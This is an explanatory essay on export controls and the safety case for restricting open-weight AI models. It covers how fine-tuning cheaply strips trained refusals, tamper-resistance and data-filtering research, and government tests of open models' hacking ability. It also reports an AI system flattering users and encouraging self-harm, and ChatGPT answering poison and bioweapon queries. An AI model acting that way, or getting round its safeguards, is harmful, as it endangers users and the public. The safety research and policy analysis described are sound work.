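# Export Controls, Bans and the Safety Case for Restricting Open-Weight AI Models

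## Chips, model weights and the points where governments can restrict them

An export control is a rule that requires a government's permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. American controls, as Cremean (2026) defines them, can also cover services, information and money. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's supply of the advanced chips that AI developers need. During 2026 the American and Chinese governments both turned to the models themselves, and much of the dispute now concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials and companies who favour restrictions often cite safety, but they also cite military rivalry, copied technology and competition, sometimes all at once. Whether the safety argument holds up is a separate question from whether the others do.

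### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers, and produces a probability for each word fragment that might come next. The stored numbers, called weights or parameters, hold everything the model has learned.

At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The developer's computers feed in a passage, compare the model's guess at the next fragment with the real one, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. They repeat this across trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training teach the model to answer questions, write code and refuse some requests. When training ends, the developer has a set of files containing the final weights.

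Running a model involves the same arithmetic as training it, but without adjusting the weights. Both require compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply, which engineers count in operations. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity can still cost millions of dollars, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

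Model files are small compared with the hardware used to train them. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the business outlet Caixin (财新网), describes a Chinese draft rule that would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, while training it can take a data centre full of chips. This difference in size largely explains why governments find chips easier to control than models.

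Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs only a small fraction of the original compute. It matters for safety because it can remove a model's trained refusals, which are stored in the weights. The other safeguards against harmful use are filters on questions and answers, monitoring and account bans. These are part of the service that the developer runs around the model, so they don't apply to a person who downloads the weights.

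### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba release open-weight models, and Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have also released them, so "open" and "Chinese" are different categories, although participants in the Washington debate often conflate them.

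"Open-source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that in science and software, "open-source" traditionally means that outsiders can see the code, data and methods. Many supposedly open AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for risk because users need them to repurpose the model. The licence matters less. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models anyway.

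Official language is less precise than this. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness". Webster took the phrase to refer to open weights, but traced it to a 2017 government plan that predates modern language models.

The open-weight category is also very wide, covering both small models tuned to run cheaply and developers' most powerful systems. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times larger than others. A rule that treats all open-weight models alike will be too strict for the small ones or too lax for the most powerful.

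### Four points at which a government can act

The earliest point governments can restrict is the supply of chips. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export controls, announced new licensing rules for advanced computing chips bound for China in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Because chips are physical objects, border officials can at least try to count them. But a developer in China can use chips without owning them by renting them in a data centre abroad and sending the work over a network. Any effect of a chip control applies to open and closed models alike, because a shortage of compute limits every model a developer trains.

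The next point where governments can impose restrictions is the model weights, which a developer can transfer to a particular recipient or publish to everyone. Controls on weights can work only before publication. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, but excluded anything that developers had already open-sourced (商务部, 2026).

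A government can also restrict access to a hosted service, where customers send text in and get text back while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Within about four months of that notice, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) classified much the same activity in the opposite way. Its spokesperson told Xinhua reporters that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as a technology export, but letting foreigners query it over the internet would not (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

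The last point is domestic use, where a government can forbid organisations in its country to run a model, whoever published it and wherever they got it. The United States has bans on government procurement of Chinese models but no blanket ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A ban that covered private companies would reach much further than one on state purchases, but it would still bind only those willing to obey it, and a criminal gang in a third country could keep running the same model.

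### Four reasons for restricting

MOFCOM gave preventing misuse and loss of control as reasons for its draft. Misuse means a person using a model to do harm, for instance by writing malicious software or working on a pathogen. Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways its operators can't stop. MOFCOM's spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 that malicious non-state actors might obtain AI tools for generating harmful code, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. These reasons form the safety case in the strict sense. It is hard to separate from security arguments in Chinese official texts because, as Webster notes, "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin.

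**Denying military advantage.** The concern here is that a rival state will use AI deliberately and competently for its own ends. BIS justified the 2022 chip rules by pointing to China's advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to faster military planning. It also cited human rights abuses, which don't fit neatly under any of the four headings. This concern differs from misuse in who does the harm, so a policy could keep a model from the Chinese army while leaving fraudsters in America with full access to it.

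Complaints about the copying of AI technology usually concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that distillers had targeted its Claude models on an industrial scale, Zhou writes. Anthropic sells access to these models, so it has a stake in the matter.

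Politicians seldom cite protecting domestic firms as a reason for restrictions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes a similar argument, that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, argues in reply that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Some companies also have a commercial interest in opposing restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. It signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, along with Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

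A single measure can serve several of these purposes. MOFCOM's October draft, for example, covers 40 technologies, of which only 23 concern AI. The list that 谢 and 黄 describe includes both a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malicious code and restrictions on engineering for lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels. The natural reading is that the polysilicon restrictions are meant to protect China's industrial lead rather than to prevent a loss of human control.

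American measures also mix purposes, usually under the heading of "national security". When BIS (2026) announced in November that it would control remote access to advanced chips, it cited sensitive technologies and threats to national security without specifying the threats. Supporters of tight controls name different ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Anthropic bases its argument on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If that process is dangerous enough to call for limits on its speed, the argument goes, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and chip controls are the way to slow China. This safety argument leads to the same policy a military planner would recommend.

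That overlap makes it easy to mistake evidence for one reason as evidence for another. If everything Anthropic alleges about distillation is true, that would establish copying, but not whether the copied model can help someone make a weapon or adds anything to what other models already offer. A laboratory test in which an open model broke into a well-defended network would bear directly on safety, whether or not the developer had copied anything. Rhodium Group calculates that robust enforcement of chip controls would double the American lead in compute over China in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. This suggests that the controls can preserve a lead, but it doesn't show whether fewer dangerous models would end up on the internet.

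The reasons sometimes connect. For example, distillation might bring powerful open-weight models out sooner, which would make copying a safety matter as well, but that claim needs its own evidence. A commercial motive does not make a company's argument wrong. OpenAI would gain from weaker open competitors and Nvidia would gain from looser chip rules, but either could still be right about the risk.

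### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence.

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules.
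- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models; freely published weights stayed exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model whose ability surprised observers around the world.
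- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- July and August 2026: Xi urged both open source and guards against loss of control. In Washington, officials floated restrictions on Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions an option.
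- October 16, 2026: China published its draft catalogue and at once began to require exporters of the listed technologies to register.
- November 19, 2026: The US rule on remote access to chips took effect. It also deleted the unenforced control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
- November 23, 2026: The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on the Entity List with six other Southeast Asian entities.
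- December 2, 2026: Rhodium Group judged that Washington would most likely muddle along between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls strictly.

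## Why an open release cannot be undone

Critics call an open release irreversible because, once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people soon hold copies on computers it doesn't control, and any of them can pass the files on. The developer can take down the original download page, and a government can order websites to remove the files, but neither can return the model to the developer's sole control.

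Irreversibility does no harm by itself, since nobody needs to recall a harmless model. For many users it is an attraction. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, points out that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that sits on your own machine. The safety argument needs two further claims: that publication strips away most of the safeguards a closed service relies on, and that whoever holds the weights can remove the rest. If both are true, a developer that misjudges a model's abilities before release can't correct the mistake afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, accepts this reasoning for models with dangerous capabilities. Publishing the weights of such a model "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

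### Which safeguards survive publication

An open release first removes the developer's ability to monitor how people use the model. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, mostly poisons, and it answered. The model should have refused, but the requests did come to light, and experts could later check how useful the answers were. If the same people had been running a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no requests to look at.

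A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but note that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filters off. The filters will still protect a business that chooses to use them. Account bans and identity checks don't carry over to an open release at all.

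Some of these safeguards can survive an open release, because many people use open models through a hosting company, which can monitor, filter and ban much as a closed developer does. The most capable models need expensive hardware, which gives some misusers a reason to go through a host. AISI allows for this when it says that developers can't apply such measures "universally" after release. But the remaining protection depends on how careful the hosts are, and a well-funded group can avoid them by buying or renting its own machines.

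A developer can withdraw a faulty model only if it has kept control of the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn this way. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the faulty one can keep using it.

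The last resort with any model is to withdraw it. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026, nobody outside the company could go on using them. Nobody can switch off an open model this way, although Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that a government could come closer than people assume, because most users get weights from a repository such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. He is probably right about ordinary users. Casper and colleagues also accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. The people the safety argument is mainly about are the most likely to make the effort to get those copies.

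After an open release, the only protections left are those in the weights, namely the refusals the developer trained into the model and any gaps in what it learned.

### Removing trained refusals

AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights. Its testers hardly needed to reverse it when they gave hacking tasks to recent open models, because refusals barely hindered them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get it to comply.

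Casper and colleagues write that further training to undo a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that are more resistant than most. Vonk, citing a September 2026 analysis by Anthropic, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the figure is plausible because larger models cost more to train further. Only one person has to pay, because that person can share the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

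*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of safeguards from 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, five of them with published defences. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, and a scoring program rated its replies to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing compliance. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models ended above 0.74. Smaller trials on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

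The condition about general knowledge matters because clumsy removal can badly damage a model. When the researchers dropped the condition, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that might make its help useful. The 0-to-1 score is also limited, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong.

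Users can remove a model's safeguards without meaning to. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores in *TamperBench*, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this kind of damage. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, then tested it. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This seems the right way to test a model before an open release, since it measures the version that a malicious user would end up with. Casper and colleagues knew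 of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive release. One approach is to train a finished model further so that later attempts to change it fail. Some methods simulate attacks during this training, while others scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

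The results have mostly been poor. People who propose defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when outsiders attack them, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which uses a small batch of examples.

*TamperBench* shows that protecting a model against tampering can make it less capable. A method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, against about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, and few developers would publish a model that had lost so much accuracy.

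Defences did better against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. The tuned defence lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. So this kind of training may prevent accidental damage or stop a half-hearted attempt, but a determined person can get past it.

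Dangerous knowledge likely remains in a released model because training late in its development tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. A little more training brings that knowledge back.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot restore knowledge that a model never learned and must teach it from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In one version, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. Filtering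 used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. The team then attacked the models by training them on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with defences added after training.

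O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone able to run 100 steps can run many more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The test questions and documents they borrowed for the experiment had cost another team more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That might stop an individual or a small group, but it wouldn't stop a government weapons programme, which has its own experts.

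When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An additional defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects helped against this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers add that if a search engine can find the dangerous passage, a person could read it without the model's help.

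Filtering works better against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents than against general tendencies such as abusive language, where it does little. Casper and colleagues point to a test in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They also list hacking as an unsolved case, because the skills for attacking software overlap closely with the skills for defending it. This limitation is serious because hacking is the ability AISI tested when it warned of irreversible risk. Removing what a model has learned about software flaws would probably also make it a worse programmer.

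The experiment used small models that weren't competitive with others of their size, and it measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Casper co-wrote the survey, *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance*, so the three are less independent than they look.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, so a developer that wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to avoid training two models.

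One method adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the training data is about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in its module, and deleting the module after training removes most of that knowledge. For an open release, the developer would delete the module before publishing and could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

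The researchers measure what a model still knows about a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing. They began with a tiny model trained on children's stories, using story topics as the sensitive subjects. With a topic's module deleted, the model scored 0.77 on that topic, against 0.78 for models that had never seen such stories. These scores are far above zero because much of predicting a story is predicting English. After an attacker fine-tuned both on the missing topics, they scored 0.86 and 0.87. A model that had learned the topics and then been trained to forget them recovered to 0.98.

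A larger experiment used a model with 800 million weights and real text on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering, and it took one training run instead of five. It worked better than filtering when only half of the training text carried subject labels. The modular model then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the filtered model, which had still been trained on the unlabelled dangerous text, scored 0.85.

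However, the simulated attacker was weak, with about half a million tokens of text per subject, hundreds of times less than *Deep Ignorance* allowed. Roland and colleagues expect a better-supplied attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They tested models from 50 million to five billion weights and found that larger ones fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. But in a separate summary, they add that the larger models still performed better on that subject than the smaller ones. Absolute ability matters more for safety than the gap with an ordinary model, because an attacker can use whatever ability remains.

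The experiments also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Nobody yet knows how training such a model to be an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic still cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer when it set out its position on them in July 2026.

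### Closed models fail too

MacCarthy objects that closed models can also lose their safeguards. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, and a rival can distil it into a new one. Users also find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past refusals. Anyone who stole the weights would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model.

These failures rule out a simple contrast between safe closed models and unsafe open ones, but the developer can still respond to most of them. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can block it for every user at once. It runs the fine-tuning service, so it can inspect the data customers send, although researchers have got harmful training past such checks. Theft and copying are closer to open release, because the developer can't retrieve what was taken. But they take effort, and a thief may prefer to keep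 the weights secret, whereas anyone can download openly released weights.

The advantage of a closed model is therefore a matter of degree, though its developer also has a chance to fix mistakes. This helps only if the developer notices the problem and acts on it. A fix also affects only future use. OpenAI can ban a person who got instructions for a poison, but it can't take the instructions back.

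MacCarthy concludes that removable safeguards are still worth having, which is true for the many people who will never try to remove them, but they do not protect against someone who will. Casper and colleagues suggest that before publishing a model, a developer can get some of the benefits of a closed model by first offering it to a small group or through its own service. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses while it can still change or withdraw the model. But a trial reveals only what people manage to do during it, and Casper and colleagues warn that modest further training can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised.

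## How much risk an open model adds

An open release does little damage, however permanent it is, if the people who would misuse the model could already get equally good help elsewhere. Researchers call the difference that a release makes its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Both terms apply to a world with the same search engines, closed models and existing open models. For any one kind of misuse, the difference between the terms is roughly the number of people who try, times the increase in their chance of success, times the damage from each success. The difference can be negative because defenders get the model too.

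Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models pose a danger to first establish how much of that danger exists without them and how well current defences handle it, and then show how much open models add. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish this marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

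The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the same test in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

The evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since 2024. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws, but none older than Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, made any progress towards using them for a serious attack. The NTIA's method is still useful, but its 2024 conclusion was about much weaker models.

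### Choosing a baseline

How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A comparison with web search and textbooks is the most likely to show added risk, since almost any capable model will add something to those. That comparison made sense when would-be attackers had no other AI to use, but now they do.

The added risk is harder to judge when open models are compared with closed ones. Closed models are usually more capable, but they have working safeguards, so an open model that is months behind can still be the best help a criminal can get. Those safeguards sometimes fail, as when people got answers about poisons from ChatGPT, so criminals can get some help from closed models too.

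A new open model adds the least risk when it is compared with the open models already available. Someone who can download a strong model gains little from a second one of the same strength, unless it is cheaper or easier to run. The first open model to reach a dangerous ability therefore adds most of the risk, and each developer who later releases a similar model can truthfully claim to have added very little.

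Most of the measurements are of capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix things before everyone has the same ability without the safeguards. The lag helps estimate one term of the formula, the rise in an attacker's chance of success, but it does not measure harm.

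### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

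AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

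That headline slightly overstates how well DeepSeek did. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then, so its lag on that test must have been more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

The lag also doesn't reflect differences in price. At advertised rates, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but they could matter a lot against many poorly defended targets.

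The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar figure for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several tests by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, against 39% for GLM-5.2 and 66% for Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April. The two open models were about equal on a private programming test.

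The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of 32 on "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, the Chrome test that Cheng and colleagues describe. It gives a model 41 real flaws that have since been repaired, along with each repair. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and a program checks how many of 16 milestones it reaches, the highest being to run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not reach the top milestone on any of the 41 flaws. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws, and their overall scores averaged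 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack on its own in one of ten attempts. The institutes take this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so the figure of 28.5 steps is higher than an ordinary customer could reach with those models. What an ordinary customer could reach matters more for marginal risk, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

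### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to the company's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). On another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

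The near-tie on CyberGym means little. The test gives a model a description of a flaw, and the model passes by making the program crash. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI suspects that top models have essentially reached the maximum possible score. ExploitBench still separates the models. Z.ai conceded the same weakness in GLM-5.3, which is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them in depth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

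Even so, further training alone raised the same base model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months.

Outside tests broadly support Z.ai's account:

- CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and found that the model could build complete attacks by itself.
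- Irregular, an AI security firm, ran 13 simulated attacks with several stages each. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

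Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier.

Moonshot's next model was more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June and the Kimi weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of downloadable models has risen. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, the model still seems to have kept a great deal of hacking ability.

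### Why the estimates differ

Lags in general ability are often shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a public index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses much the same method with a related index and finds some of the shortest lags.

| Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag | Source |
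|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability, some private tests | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability, public index | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability, public index | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
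| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, public index | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability, public index | 175 days at release | Raschka |

Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 or six months behind, depending on the estimate, and CAISI's results suggest why. On a well-known public set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, a difference too small to separate them clearly. On CAISI's private programming test, the scores were 42% and 80%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by accident, much more easily than to tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost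 a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model hadn't changed. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A measure of how much warning defenders get should start when they get access, which for Mythos Preview was April, when Anthropic gave it to selected organisations.

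The hardest problem is that closed models improve in jumps. In its June analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. A lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that an open model has just matched. In July, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet it scored 21% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. The four months were counted back to February, before the jump. AISI pointed out that this lag doesn't show how long open models would take to repeat the jump.

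In May, Cheng and colleagues, who also work for Anthropic, predicted that models of the Mythos class would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 is a fair guide, this had happened by December, after a little under six months.

For hacking, I read the table as putting open models about half a year behind the best closed models, but a single number leaves out too much to put into a law. A reasonable range is four to seven months for the strongest open model at a given time. The lag is longer for long attacks than for short tasks, and the next jump in capability may well lengthen it. In general ability, the best open models have recently been two to six months behind.

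### Biology

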